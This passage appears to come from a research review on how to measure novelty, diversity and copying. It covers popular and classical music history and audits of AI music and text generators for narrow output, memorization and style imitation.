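An effective number gives little weight to rare items, so a year with ten styles scores close to one if a single style accounts for nearly all the hits. The number of topics and the spread changed most. Both fell to a minimum around 1984, when aggressive drums and loud guitars dominated the charts, then rose to a maximum in the early 2000s.

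### A narrower palette

In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) did find narrowing in a much larger collection of 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. They turned each beat of music into a codeword that records which of the twelve notes of the scale are sounding, and made similar codewords for timbre. For each year, they drew ten samples of a million beats from the five-year window around it.

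The vocabulary of pitches hardly changed in half a century. Rankings of pitch codewords by how often musicians used them had an average correlation of 0.97 between any two years, where 1 means the same order. But the way musicians moved from one codeword to the next did change. In a network that links codewords by these transitions, the average shortest path between two codewords grew from 2.9 to 3.2 links. The clustering coefficient, which is roughly the chance that two codewords linked to a third are also linked to each other, fell from 0.65 to 0.45. Serrà and colleagues interpret this as a growing restriction, with fewer options at each step.

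From 1965 on, common timbres also became more common and rare ones rarer. But which timbres were common changed over time (the average correlation between years was only 0.57), and this may have kept listeners from noticing the narrowing. Recordings also got louder, with the median level rising from −22 to −13 decibels relative to the maximum a digital file can hold. The researchers suggest that an old tune with slightly simpler chord progressions, new instruments and a louder recording could easily pass for something groundbreaking.

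The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that timbre narrowed between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, but they differ on what happened next. One reason is that Mauch and colleagues studied only hits, while Serrà and colleagues used a larger collection that was not restricted to the charts. The two groups also measured different kinds of variety. Serrà and colleagues analysed pools of beats, whereas the spread that Mauch and colleagues calculated depends on differences between whole songs. If five songs are played entirely on guitar and five entirely on synthesizer, the pool of their beats is half guitar and half synthesizer. Ten songs that each use both instruments half the time produce the same pool, even though they differ much less from one another. Rap could therefore have made the charts more diverse by adding songs unlike any others, even if it relied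 on a small set of timbres that made the pool more concentrated.

Neither study measured rhythm, which is a serious gap for funk and rap. Flexer (2026), in the review *On computational approaches to Pop music culture*, points out that the larger collection contains no audio, only features that a company derived from it. Flexer also cites criticism of how Mauch and colleagues located their revolutions.

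The dates of musical revolutions depend on which features are measured. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) analyzed only the pitch and rhythm of the main melodies of top hits from 1950 to 2023. They found major revolutions in 1975 and 2000 and a smaller one in 1996, none of which matches the dates found by measuring harmony and timbre. Melodies became less complex with each revolution.

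Studies of lyrics point in a similar direction. *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive* reports this trend in English-language songs over five decades, and *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) finds that lyrics from a prominent Italian festival have grown more alike in meaning. But simpler music isn't necessarily less new. The first piece to hold one chord for twenty minutes was very simple, yet it must have been startling. *Diachronic Modeling of Tonal Coherence on the Tonnetz* (2026) raises a related objection to ranking genres from simple to complex, because genres may organize harmony in different ways, not just to different degrees.

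### Four centuries of scores

Dated scores let researchers compare works with their predecessors over a much longer period. González-Espinoza and Plotkin (2023) used 5,374 scores in *Quantifying the evolution of harmony and novelty in western classical music*. Their program estimated the key of each bar relative to the main key of the piece, then counted how often one key followed another. They defined a piece's novelty as the extra information per step that someone would need to describe its key changes after learning only from music of earlier years.

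Suppose a piece always moves from its home key to the same second key. Each instance adds 1 bit of information if earlier composers made that move half the time, and 6.6 bits if they made it 1% of the time. A piece that repeats common moves therefore scores low, even if it is beautiful.

Novelty on this measure fell in the early Classical period, after about 1750, then rose towards the end of that period and through the Romantic and modern ones. Mozart scored as one of the least innovative composers. In the paper's list of extremes, the least novel Classical-period piece is a set of dances that Beethoven wrote in 1798, which scored 0.17, and the most novel is the first movement of a Schubert piano sonata from 1817, which scored 1.64. Even Beethoven, the usual example of a radical artist, wrote some thoroughly conventional music, so a fair audit of a machine would compare its typical output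 with typical human output as well as with masterpieces like the Fifth Symphony.

The measure is fairly rough. In Beethoven's string quartets, the program agreed with musicologists about the key of a bar 68% of the time, though some of its differing answers were plausible. Wrong dates also affect the results, because dating a work too early removes some of its real predecessors from the comparison. The list dates a madrigal from Gesualdo's fourth book to 1570, when the composer was a small child, although the book came out in 1596. It gives that madrigal the highest novelty of its period.

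Other measures show different trends. Nakamura and Kaneko found that the share of tritones rose steadily through the Classical period. *Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) finds that classical music became less complex over time.

### Whether unusual music finds followers

Park, Nam and Park (2019), in *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts*, measured novelty and influence in 900 piano works by 19 composers. They treated each set of simultaneous notes as a codeword and used earlier works to estimate the probability p of each transition between codewords, adding one imaginary occurrence of every possible transition so that unseen ones would not have zero probability. A work's novelty is the average of log₁₀(1/p) over its transitions. To measure a composer's influence on a later work, they deleted that composer's music from the record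 and calculated how much less probable the later work became. This is close to the test that Liang and Lu proposed for dependence on a source, but it requires little enough computation to be practical.

Classical works had the lowest average novelty, at 4.40, compared with 4.78 for Romantic works. Baroque works also averaged 4.78, but the researchers had little confidence in that figure because the archive contained few earlier works to compare them with. The earliest works in any archive look original for this reason. The method also counts a familiar progression as new if a composer moves it to an unusual key or octave, a problem that González-Espinoza and Plotkin avoided.

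A composer's novelty often didn't match his influence. Handel was less novel than Bach but had more influence on Classical and Romantic composers. Beethoven ranked in the lower half for novelty. He, Schubert and Liszt were less novel than Mendelssohn and Schumann but eventually more influential. Muzio Clementi varied his own style as much as Beethoven did, yet his music was conventional compared with other composers' work. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a shared transition doesn't prove borrowing, since two composers may have found it separately or taken it from a third. Their measure also ignores large-scale form, so it doesn't count Beethoven's development of the sonata, for which people often admire him.

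Georges (2017), in *Western classical music development*, compared 500 composers without using any notes at all. One database listed who had a documented influence on whom, and another listed 298 traits such as period, place and the kinds of piece each composer wrote. For two composers, let a be the number of influences they share, b and c the numbers that only one of them has, and d the number that neither has. Their similarity is then

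(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. Debussy and Ravel score 0.59. The same formula applies to traits.

On average, composers were significantly similar on both counts to 28% of their older contemporaries, but to only 4% of those who had died in the 25 years before their birth. Georges interprets this as composers imitating the living and departing from the recently dead. But part of that departure results from how the database defines its traits. It treats symphonies of 1750–1825 and those of 1825–1925 as separate traits, so symphonists from the two periods differ even if their symphonies sound alike.

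The top twenty composers had more in common with older contemporaries than the average composer did. They were also more likely to share a contemporary's influences while writing different kinds of music (31% of cases, compared with 19% for the average composer). For Beethoven the figure was 42%, compared with 16% for the average Classical composer. Historians have probably documented the influences on famous composers more thoroughly, which makes overlaps easier to find. Even so, these figures don't support the idea that great artists owe the least to others.

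Researchers can compare a popular song's novelty with its sales and airplay. O'Toole and Horvát (2022), in *Novelty and Cultural Evolution in Modern Popular Music*, studied 14,248 songs that reached the Hot 100 between 1974 and 2013. They described each song's sound with 13 features, such as energy and danceability, and used a language model to turn its lyrics into 100 numbers. They then calculated the song's distance from the average song of the same genre and year. The novelty score is the number of standard deviations by which that distance is above or below the usual distance, so a 1985 rock song with a score of 1 is clearly odder than most rock songs of that year.

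This score compares a song with its contemporaries, not with earlier songs. A faithful revival of 1950s doo-wop would have scored high in 1985, even though the style was decades old. The features also leave out a lot. Prince's "When Doves Cry" (1984) is famous for having no bass line, yet it scores −0.63 for sound, below about three-quarters of songs.

Songs with the longest chart runs clustered slightly below average novelty, at around −0.3 for sound and −0.2 for lyrics. O'Toole and Horvát take this as evidence that audiences like songs to be different, but not too different. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the median song has similar scores, −0.21 for sound and −0.09 for lyrics. As they describe it, their calculation estimates the number of long-running songs at each level of novelty, not the share of songs at that level that had long runs. If every song had the same one-in-ten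 chance of a long run, the estimate would still peak where songs are most common. Earlier studies they cite did find an advantage for moderately unusual songs after accounting for the artist's previous hits, the genre and the record label.

The researchers estimated a song's influence by checking whether its genre moved towards it over the next three years. How long the song stayed on the chart did not predict this. Among songs with similar chart runs, those with an unusual sound were more likely to be influential by this measure, and those with unusual lyrics were less likely. But a genre can move towards a song that had no effect on it. The Beatles were ahead of the charts on two dimensions where the trend had started without them, and a measure like this would have credited them with that trend.

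In the same study, a program trained to guess which of four decades a song came from was right 52–60% of the time from its sound, depending on the genre, and 42–48% of the time from its lyrics. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. This suggests that genres change over time, but that a large share of human hits could have come from another decade, at least on these features. A song can also borrow from older music and still be part of a change. N.W.A's "Straight Outta Compton" (1988), released shortly before rap transformed the charts, uses a drum solo from a 1969 record by the Winstons.

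### How a fault became a style

*The cultural evolution of distortion in music* (Bryant and Smaldino, 2025) traces where one new sound came from and why people kept it, which statistics on finished works can't show. According to several stories about early rock and blues, guitar distortion began by accident, with speaker cones damaged in transport and cheap amplifiers turned up too high. Players liked the gritty result and began to alter their equipment on purpose. The fuzz pedal arrived in the early 1960s, and by the 1990s artists such as Merzbow were making noise pieces with no discernible rhythm or melody.

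Distortion resembles the harsh sound of a scream, and in experiments it made neutral music seem more intense and more negative. Bryant and Smaldino argue that this helps explain its success with some groups. People can learn to enjoy distortion, as they learn to enjoy spicy food, and a sound that puts off outsiders is a good marker of membership in a group that wants to stand apart.

Their computer model represents two groups of agents, each with a preferred level of distortion x. An agent's payoff from an encounter is

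V = e^(−α(x − θ)²) · e^(−β(x − y)²) + 1 − e^(−γ(x − z)²)

where θ is the level that works best for some practical purpose, y is the partner's level and z is the other group's average. The weights α, β and γ say how much it matters to be near the practical optimum, to match one's partner and to differ from the other group. After each round, agents copy others, preferring those with high payoffs and often those in their own group.

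Suppose the other group is at the optimum, 0, and an agent meets a partner with the same level as its own. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.06, a level of 3 gives a payoff of 0.95, less than the 1.00 for staying at 0. If α is only 0.02, the same level gives 1.20. Accordingly, both groups in the simulations settled near the optimum when α was 0.06 and split into two distinct norms when it was 0.02. Without a reward for being different, the population always converges.

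The model explains how distortion could become a norm in one scene and remain a nuisance in another. But Bryant and Smaldino fixed the two groups in advance and gave them a single trait, so the model can't produce the repeated splitting of metal into subgenres. It also treats liking as a payoff, an assumption not tested against listeners. For machine-made music, the history of distortion matters as much as the model. If the stories are right, the first distorted guitar sound came from an equipment fault, and people contributed by hearing it as music and forming a scene around it. A generative system can also produce faults, but people still have to want the resulting sounds.

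### Charts in the years of AI music

Few archives yet extend far enough to show whether AI has changed the pace of musical innovation. The chart studies of harmony and timbre end in 2010, and Hamilton and Pearce's melodies end in 2023, just as programs that generate whole songs were reaching the public. The last revolution in the melody data was in 2000, so human songwriters had already gone more than twenty years without another. A decade without one after 2023 would therefore not by itself show that AI had slowed innovation.

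Pessa, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability*, tracked rankings on the Hot 100 up to January 2026 but did not analyse the music itself. Averaged over the chart's whole history, half the songs drop off within about seven weeks. Movement within the chart used to account for most of the weekly change, but since 2010 songs entering and leaving have contributed about as much. The researchers call these arrivals and departures "innovation". Their definition includes old songs that return to the chart, so Brenda Lee's "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree", recorded in 1958, has counted as an innovation 15 times. The contribution from arrivals and departures also began to grow more than a decade before AI songs could have caused it.

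### Why archives don't identify causes

Even a perfect record of musical change would not establish its causes. The revolution of 1991 is an example. Rap had inventive artists, but it also had cheap samplers and, from 1988, the television programme "Yo! MTV Raps", which some histories credit with rap's rise. Migration played a part too, since DJ Kool Herc, often described as the founder of hip-hop, had moved to the Bronx from Jamaica. In November 1991, Billboard also began compiling the Hot 100 from electronic counts of sales and airplay instead of reports from shops and radio stations, which changed what the chart recorded. This happened some months after the revolution's estimated peak, but within the years that the method compares. All these causes overlap in time, and Mauch and colleagues say they did not address causes.

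The role of artists is especially hard to isolate because people made nearly all the music in these archives. Researchers can compare periods with different instruments or record companies, but they have no period without human musicians for comparison.

Charts also record when a style became popular, not when somebody invented it. Rap developed in the South Bronx in the 1970s but was very rare in the Hot 100 before the mid-1980s. Most experimental music never reaches the charts. A generated track unlike anything in the charts might therefore still resemble music that people had been playing in small clubs for years.

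## Audits of generated music for diversity, novelty and copying

Audits of generated music give more support to the weak claim, that culture would develop within a narrower range, than to the strong one. In one audit of about 150,000 generated tracks, three openly available models produced a narrower range of music than human musicians do, whichever prompting method was used. Tests for outright copying have found little of it, although some would have missed most copies. None of these audits compared generated music with a dated record of earlier human music, so they don't show whether any of it is historically new.

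### Distance from earlier music

To measure how far a piece departs from earlier music, researchers often turn each recording into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a trained model calculates in such a way that similar recordings get similar lists. Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, propose comparing two embeddings a and b by their cosine distance,

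1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The novelty of a piece is then either its average distance from the works in a reference set or its minimum distance, meaning the distance to the nearest work.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two, the first for how much guitar a recording has and the second for how much synthesizer. A system learns from two songs, one with guitar only and one with both instruments. It then generates a piece for synthesizer only, at (0, 1). A musician had released a very similar piece years earlier, but it is not in the training data.

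| Earlier work | Embedding | Distance from the generated piece |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar song (training data) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Song with both instruments (training data) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Synthesizer piece (not in the training data) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.04 |

The generated piece differs from the training data, with a minimum distance of 0.40 and an average of 0.70. Adding the musician's piece to the reference set reduces the minimum to 0.04, so the generated piece is not historically new. The survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) similarly notes that a built-in rule against plagiarism can stop a program from repeating its training data, but not from reinventing music that it never learned from.

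The average distance in the example drops only to 0.48, so someone looking only at the average might still think the piece was new. An exact copy of the most unusual work in a collection would have a high average distance but a minimum distance of zero. The minimum is therefore the better test for a derivative piece. However, adding works to the reference set can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minimum distances from a small archive and a large one aren't comparable.

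Both measures also require access to the earlier works, which outsiders often lack. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) includes comparison tables with 105 entries. For 43 of them, including two commercial products, the developers describe the training data as in-house or collected from the web, or don't describe it at all. Outsiders can't calculate whether a track from one of these systems is new even to that system. Nobody can fully test for novelty to history, because no archive holds everything that people have recorded or performed.

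Scores also depend on the choice of embedding. Rossignol and colleagues warn that no embedding is standard and that scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model. Some embeddings crowd all recordings into a narrow range of directions, which makes the recordings look alike.

### Novelty, surprise and value

Boden held that a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable, and Rossignol and colleagues propose separate measures for each quality. In the simplest sense, a chord is surprising if the listener had little reason to expect it. After the chords C, G, A minor, F and G, most listeners to Western pop expect C. The information they get from the next chord, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. If C comes next 80% of the time in the music they know, hearing it gives them 0.3 bits, while an A minor chord that comes next 5% of the time gives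 them 4.3 bits.

These probabilities depend on the listener, so the researchers would estimate them from music that a given group has probably heard. For someone born in 2000, they would use everything released since 1950, plus a list of older classics. By these definitions, González-Espinoza and Plotkin measured something closer to surprise than to novelty in old scores, since they also calculated how improbable each step was.

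Music can be novel without being very surprising, or the reverse. A piece that holds one new sound for ten minutes is very different from all other music but becomes predictable almost at once. A song in a familiar style can take an unexpected turn every few bars.

Boden described two further kinds of surprise, and neither has a usable measure. One is the feeling that an odd idea fits something the listener already knew. The other comes from an idea that had seemed impossible, as when composers gave up keys in the early twentieth century. The second corresponds to what Boden called transformation, so it matters most to people who doubt that machines could equal Beethoven. Rossignol and colleagues list three necessary conditions for transformation: extreme novelty, extreme surprise, and the failure of existing models to classify the piece. A corrupted audio file might meet all three. The first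 atonal works differ from such a file because musicians and listeners took them up, which no measurement made on the day of release can detect.

Value is even harder to measure. One proposed measure tracks how strongly a piece departs from emotional neutrality, but software estimates emotion poorly. In an earlier study the researchers cite, the software's estimates explained 58% of the variation in how energetic listeners found music, but only 28% in how positive they found it.

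Rossignol and colleagues did not test any of these measures against listeners and describe their contribution as conceptual. The most directly relevant listening experiment is in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation* (Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà, 2023), where 43 people with varying amounts of musical training judged unfinished pieces by an AI composing assistant. According to Rossignol and colleagues, value and novelty were enough to predict how creative the listeners found a piece, and the listeners' ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable.

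Rossignol and colleagues reply that listeners may struggle to tell the two apart by introspection, especially in unfinished pieces, while a program could tell them apart in finished ones. They call this an open question. A study of 43 people could also have missed a real difference. But if audiences are to select the music that lasts, the differences they can hear matter more than those only a program can detect.

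Other automatic measures have a similar problem. Rossignol and colleagues cite a benchmark in which people chose between two clips more than 15,000 times. The clips came from a set of 6,000 generated by 12 models. A standard statistic for comparing generated with real music agreed with those choices only when calculated from certain embeddings.

### Three models and 150,000 tracks

Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADLIBS*, set out to discover what range of music text-to-music models produce, instead of how well they answer a single request. They tested three widely used models that anyone can download. MusicGen predicts a track piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, while ACE-Step and DiffRhythm use diffusion. The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts from each of five methods:

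- Blank prompts contain no text at all.
- Keyword prompts combine one of four moods, one of four styles and one of four instruments, as in "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar". Only 64 such prompts are possible, so each one recurs many times.
- Template prompts take a caption that a person wrote for a real track and swap its nouns, verbs and descriptive words for others, as in the party game Mad Libs.
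- Grammar prompts follow common sequences of word types in those captions and fill them with musical vocabulary. This was the only method that never repeated a prompt.
- Dependency prompts also swap words in captions, but take account of where each word stands in relation to the main noun or verb.

All the generated tracks were instrumental and lasted 90 seconds, except those from MusicGen, which can't produce tracks longer than 30 seconds. Keating and colleagues compared them with 10,000 human-made tracks from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of about 55,000 freely licensed recordings. They also used the Song Describer Dataset, which has about 700 tracks from the same collection with written captions.

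To measure diversity, they embedded every track with CLAP, a model trained to match audio with text descriptions, and averaged the cosine distance between pairs of tracks from the same source.

| Source | Mean distance between two tracks |
|---|---|
| Human musicians (Song Describer) | 0.61 |
| DiffRhythm | 0.52 |
| MusicGen | 0.42 |
| ACE-Step | 0.33 |

Differences in particular musical features explain some of the gap. All three models produced tracks with very few instruments at least two and a half times as often as human musicians did. Piano, drums and bass guitar made up a larger share of the instruments than in human music, and keys that are common in human music, such as C and G major, appeared even more often. Loudness also varied less from track to track. ACE-Step rarely used synthesizers or electric guitars, and it almost never used certain keys, whatever the prompt.

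ACE-Step is the newest of the three models and matched its prompts most closely, as measured by CLAP, but its output varied the least. Keating and colleagues call this a troubling trend towards narrower output. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the other two don't fit it, because DiffRhythm matched its prompts better than MusicGen and also varied more.

The finding about ACE-Step itself has some independent support. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, prompted it with short recordings and used a different embedding to measure how similar its outputs were to unrelated prompts. With prompts from their own model's training recordings, the average similarity was 0.12 for ACE-Step and 0.01 for their model. They concluded that ACE-Step's outputs resemble one another. Most of them work for Neutune, which built the rival model, so they had an interest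 in the comparison.

### Whether the model or the prompt matters more

Keating and colleagues also compared how much the distribution of each musical feature shifted when they changed the model with how much it shifted when they changed the prompting method. For features that come in categories, they used total variation distance, which is the share of tracks that would have to change category to make two distributions match. If 30% of one model's tracks are in C major and 10% of another's are, with the missing 20% spread over other keys, the distance is 0.2.

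For a typical feature, changing the prompting method had 24% as much effect as changing the model, or 36% with blank prompts included. But the largest shift between prompting methods was typically 78% of the largest shift between models, or 95% with blank prompts. The researchers suggest that users may feel in control while the model mostly determines the music they get.

The comparison doesn't show that an individual prompt has little effect. If two prompting methods both asked for piano a quarter of the time, a model that followed every prompt would produce the same amount of piano under both, and the test would find no effect of prompting. Three of the five methods took their vocabulary and sentence patterns from the same captions, so some similarity was likely. The keyword prompts are stronger evidence, because they named only four instruments, yet electric guitars appeared about as often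 as with prompts that used a much larger vocabulary. This suggests that the models often defaulted to certain instruments, as Keating and colleagues argue.

On a few features, the models' tracks varied as much as the human tracks or more. Their tempos varied at least as much, and MusicGen's varied more, although the measure treats some widely separated tempos as the same. DiffRhythm used the twelve notes of the scale about as evenly as the human tracks did. Given blank prompts, MusicGen produced some tracks whose loudness fluctuated more than that of any human track.

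The results for silence were also mixed. About 9% of ACE-Step's tracks and 8% of DiffRhythm's contained a silent moment, compared with 7% of the human tracks and 0.3% of MusicGen's. MusicGen's clips are a third as long as the other models', which leaves less room for silence, but length alone is unlikely to explain a more than twentyfold difference. An automatic count can't distinguish a dramatic pause from a gap where generation failed.

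Several features of the audit limit how far its results apply to AI music in general. Keating and colleagues left every model on its default settings, as a typical user would. Making unlikely tokens more common, as described earlier, might have widened the range of music produced. They tested no leading commercial system. They did not include Suno or Udio, and they had hoped to include Google's Lyria, but its usage limits ruled out a test on this scale. Their prompts were random, whereas real users choose what to ask for.

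The comparison may also favor the human tracks, because some of them contain singing and none of the generated ones were meant to. The researchers ignored vocals when they counted instruments, but singing would still affect the embeddings and probably increase the distances between human tracks. On the other hand, they expect, but did not test, that commercial music is more varied than freely licensed music. If so, their comparison understates the gap.

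Even a perfect version of this audit would measure diversity rather than historical novelty, because a faithful imitation of the whole Jamendo collection would score as high as the human musicians. The audit supports the claim that, in ordinary use, these three models produce a narrower range of music than human musicians do, but it doesn't show whether that range falls within what people had already done.

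### How often music models copy

Musicians often borrow from each other, so a test for copying has to allow for a normal amount of resemblance. Yin, Reuben and colleagues (2021), in *A Good Algorithm Does Not Steal*, introduced an "originality report" that first measures how much the composers in a collection borrowed from themselves and one another. It then moves a window along each generated piece, compares each passage with the training music and checks whether the resemblance exceeds that human level. The report shows where in a piece copying occurs and how much there is.

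They applied the report to a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on musical notes. When they stopped training at the usual point, the model tended to repeat a single note, and its output was neither good nor original. With further training, it began to copy excerpts from its training data. In a longer version of the paper, *Measuring When a Music Generation Algorithm Copies Too Much* (2022), Yin and colleagues found that more training music did not solve the problem. Levine and Weiss found a similarly narrow gap between copying and incoherence in image generators.

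Those models were small by today's standards. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite evidence that audio models memorize more when they have less training data, so a model trained on millions of songs might copy less. They add that few developers check for copying. The team that built YuE, an open model that turns lyrics into whole songs, did check.

To test YuE for copying, its developers gave it 30 seconds of a song from its training data and the original lyrics, the setting in which they most expected copying. They repeated this for 1,200 songs, then used a program that recognizes cover versions to score the similarity between training songs and generated ones. The highest 1% of scores were well below those for known cover versions, and moderate even compared with those for songs in the same genre. The developers noticed a few short repeated patterns, mostly in percussion, and concluded that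 YuE does not copy extensively.

That conclusion is better supported for the average song than for rare copies. If the developers compared every training song with every generated one, as their description suggests, there were 1.44 million pairs, and the most similar 1% contained 14,400. A hundred copies would have made up less than 1% of that group and hardly affected its distribution. Kim and colleagues note that other researchers have since obtained training songs from released models using lyrics alone.

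In their own audit, from October 2026, Kim and colleagues checked suspected copies by ear. Their generator, MixAudio, produces stems, the separate instrument parts of a track. It takes recordings as prompts instead of text, and it can also fit the new part to an existing accompaniment. The researchers generated 994 stems for melody instruments, half of them with the exact inputs from training, which is when copying is most likely. They used four search programs to find the closest match to each stem in the training data. Three of the researchers then listened to the 171 stems that at least one program had flagged and decided by majority vote whether each was a copy.

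The audit found that copying was rare. It confirmed 32 copies, but 31 of them may not have come from memorization. The training data contained some recordings twice, under separate registrations, so a stem that sounded like its prompt also matched the second registration of the same recording. Listening couldn't show whether the model had memorized the recording or simply followed the prompt. In the remaining case, the model reproduced a recording that was not among its inputs. It did so again in all eight repetitions with the same inputs, but in none of eight without the accompaniment.

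The count of one unexplained copy in 994 stems is a minimum, because nobody listened to the stems that all four programs cleared. The audit also left out bass, drums and singing, and covered only one company's model and catalogue. Modrzejewski and colleagues write that, in general, a memorization test can show reproduction under particular conditions but can't prove that a system will never reproduce protected music.

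In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that two versions of the model behind Suno, a leading commercial system, had infringed copyright in six compositions. It found both memorization in the model and reproduction in the output. The judgment is not final. Six works are enough to show that a commercial model can memorize music, but not to estimate how often it does.

### What the detectors miss

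Kim and colleagues used people's judgments of the flagged stems to test programs that search for copies. CLAP, the embedding used for the diversity figures in *MADLIBS*, found one of the 32 confirmed copies. Nearly everything it flagged was similar only in timbre. Of two tests that developers had used on earlier models, the MusicGen team's flagged four stems, none of which was a copy, and the MusicLM team's found one copy but also flagged 33 unrelated stems. The researchers' own program, which compares melody and harmony, found 29 copies, but about half of the stems it flagged were not copies.

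This comparison somewhat favours the researchers' program, because they used it to help choose which stems people heard. But they also used CLAP for this, and it still missed almost everything. An earlier developer's report of little or no copying may therefore mean only that the test couldn't detect copies.

Embedding distance is also an unreliable measure of novelty if the embedding responds mostly to timbre. An old tune can seem new because it is played on an unusual synthesizer, and a new tune can seem derivative because it is played on an ordinary piano. The *MADLIBS* figures partly reflect this problem, so they may measure the range of sounds in generated music more than the range of melodies.

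An analysis of 17 plagiarism lawsuits, cited in *MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025), found that melody mattered most, usually together with another element such as rhythm. Three-chord progressions and standard drum patterns don't count, because thousands of songs share them. Many earlier tools for recordings could find only exact repetition. To train a detector for copied tunes, Lu and colleagues made three variations of each of 1,568 songs, changing the instruments, key, tempo and accompaniment but keeping the melody nearly intact.

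### Imitating an artist without copying a song

A model can also imitate an artist's style without reproducing any particular work. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of this inside ACE-Step 1.5. The researchers gave the model the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, without naming the artist or requesting a style. They trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from the model's internal numbers and tested it on songs left out of its training.

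The classifier was right 34% of the time when it used numbers from the part of the model that processes lyrics, compared with 1% for random guessing. A classifier that only counted words was right 8.5% of the time, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result. The model had apparently learned to associate ways of writing with particular artists, without anybody labelling these associations for this purpose.

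Some of this information survived in the music. A classifier trained on embeddings of the generated audio identified the artist 11% of the time, compared with 45% for the original recordings. Genre explains part of this accuracy, since recognizing a song as country leaves far fewer possible artists. But within single genres, accuracy was still above the 5% expected by chance, ranging from 13% for pop to 21% for rock.

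Vohra and colleagues ran no formal listening test, so these figures don't establish that listeners would notice an imitation. The study also has no human comparison. A songwriter given an unfamiliar Bob Dylan lyric might well produce something that sounded a bit like Dylan, simply because the words suggest it.

Memorization and style imitation need separate tests because a song can move closer to a particular original while sounding less like the artist who recorded it. ACE-Step can first write its own description of the music from the lyrics and then follow it. With this feature on, the classifier identified the artist 10% of the time instead of 11%. But a program for recognizing cover versions placed the original recording among its ten closest matches, out of 2,000, in 5.5% of cases instead of 2.2% (chance is 0.5%). The researchers listened informally to some of these songs and thought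 that they followed the originals more closely in tune and structure, but often with the wrong kind of voice or instruments.

The separation isn't complete, because if a model reproduced several Dylan songs, the copies would share Dylan's sound, and a classifier trained on some of them would recognize the others. So memorization may explain part of the 11%. ACE-Step's developers have not documented their 1.8 million training songs, so Vohra and colleagues couldn't check which of the 2,000 songs the model had learned from.

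### Copying rates and originality

Music with a low copying rate can have almost any level of originality. A program that played random notes would pass most copying tests, and so would one that kept writing conventional twelve-bar blues with slightly different tunes. Liang and Lu showed that an output can also depend on a single earlier work without resembling it closely enough for a similarity test to detect the connection.

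*Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) compared each two-bar stretch of generated melody with every such stretch in the training data and recorded the closest match. It did the same for human music that the model had not been trained on. On average, the generated melodies were about as close to the training data as the unseen human pieces were.

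This is good evidence against the claim that such a system just pastes old tunes together, and it also shows how much human melodies resemble one another. But the measure doesn't show whether the system contributes anything its genre lacked, because a model that perfectly reproduced the genre's habits and never went beyond them would get the same result.

Copying tests can also err in the other direction. An audit that looks for matching audio would flag "Straight Outta Compton" for its borrowed drum solo but pass a competent blues with a new tune.

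## Audits of generated writing for originality and imitation

Researchers can check writing for borrowing more closely than they can check music, because a program can search hundreds of millions of documents for an exact sequence of words. The results resemble those for music. Stories by language models, including models released in 2026, are more alike than stories by people, which supports the weak claim that culture would develop within a narrower range. Yet readers often like the model's version at least as much, and a model trained on one author's books can imitate that author better than trained writers can.

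### Searching for borrowed phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that don't occur in a reference collection. The sentence "The rain had stopped by the time the cardinal sold his bicycle" has twelve words and therefore eight five-word sequences. If the first four occur in the collection and the last four don't, the sentence has a five-gram novelty of 50%. The result depends heavily on n, because people have written nearly every two-word sequence in that sentence before, but probably nobody has written all twelve words in that order.

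Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, built a measure called the Creativity Index on this idea. For a minimum length L, they count a word as unique if it belongs to no matching sequence of L or more words. In the example, with L = 5, the matching sequences cover the first eight words, so four of the twelve words are unique, or 33%. The index adds up these shares as the minimum length grows:

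Creativity Index = uniq(L) + uniq(L + 1) + uniq(L + 2) + …

A long borrowed passage therefore costs a text more than a short one.

"AI as Humanity's Salieri" searched 900 million web documents for phrases from published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches, and from texts that GPT-3, ChatGPT and three other early models wrote as continuations of a human text's opening sentence. It gave each text a creativity index, which is higher when less of the wording appears in those documents. The index for human writing was 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. When the search also counted close paraphrases, the gap for novels grew to 103%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

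These are old models, and the researchers deliberately compared them with accomplished authors. GPT-4 was already hard to test because its training data was newer than the web collection. Lu and colleagues instead searched text written by three other models, and human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembled that of other models, but not that it borrowed from people. Outsiders still can't search the leading models' training data, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier models need only one text*.

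The index also ignores dates. It compares Hemingway, who died in 1961, with web text written decades later, so a phrase that others picked up from him can count against him. The researchers removed documents that copied, quoted or cited a text, but this wouldn't catch phrases that had passed into general use. Classic literature still scored 14% higher than books published in 2023. The researchers suggest that the classics have richer language and more complex themes. The classics may also have scored higher because old-fashioned wording is rare on the modern web.

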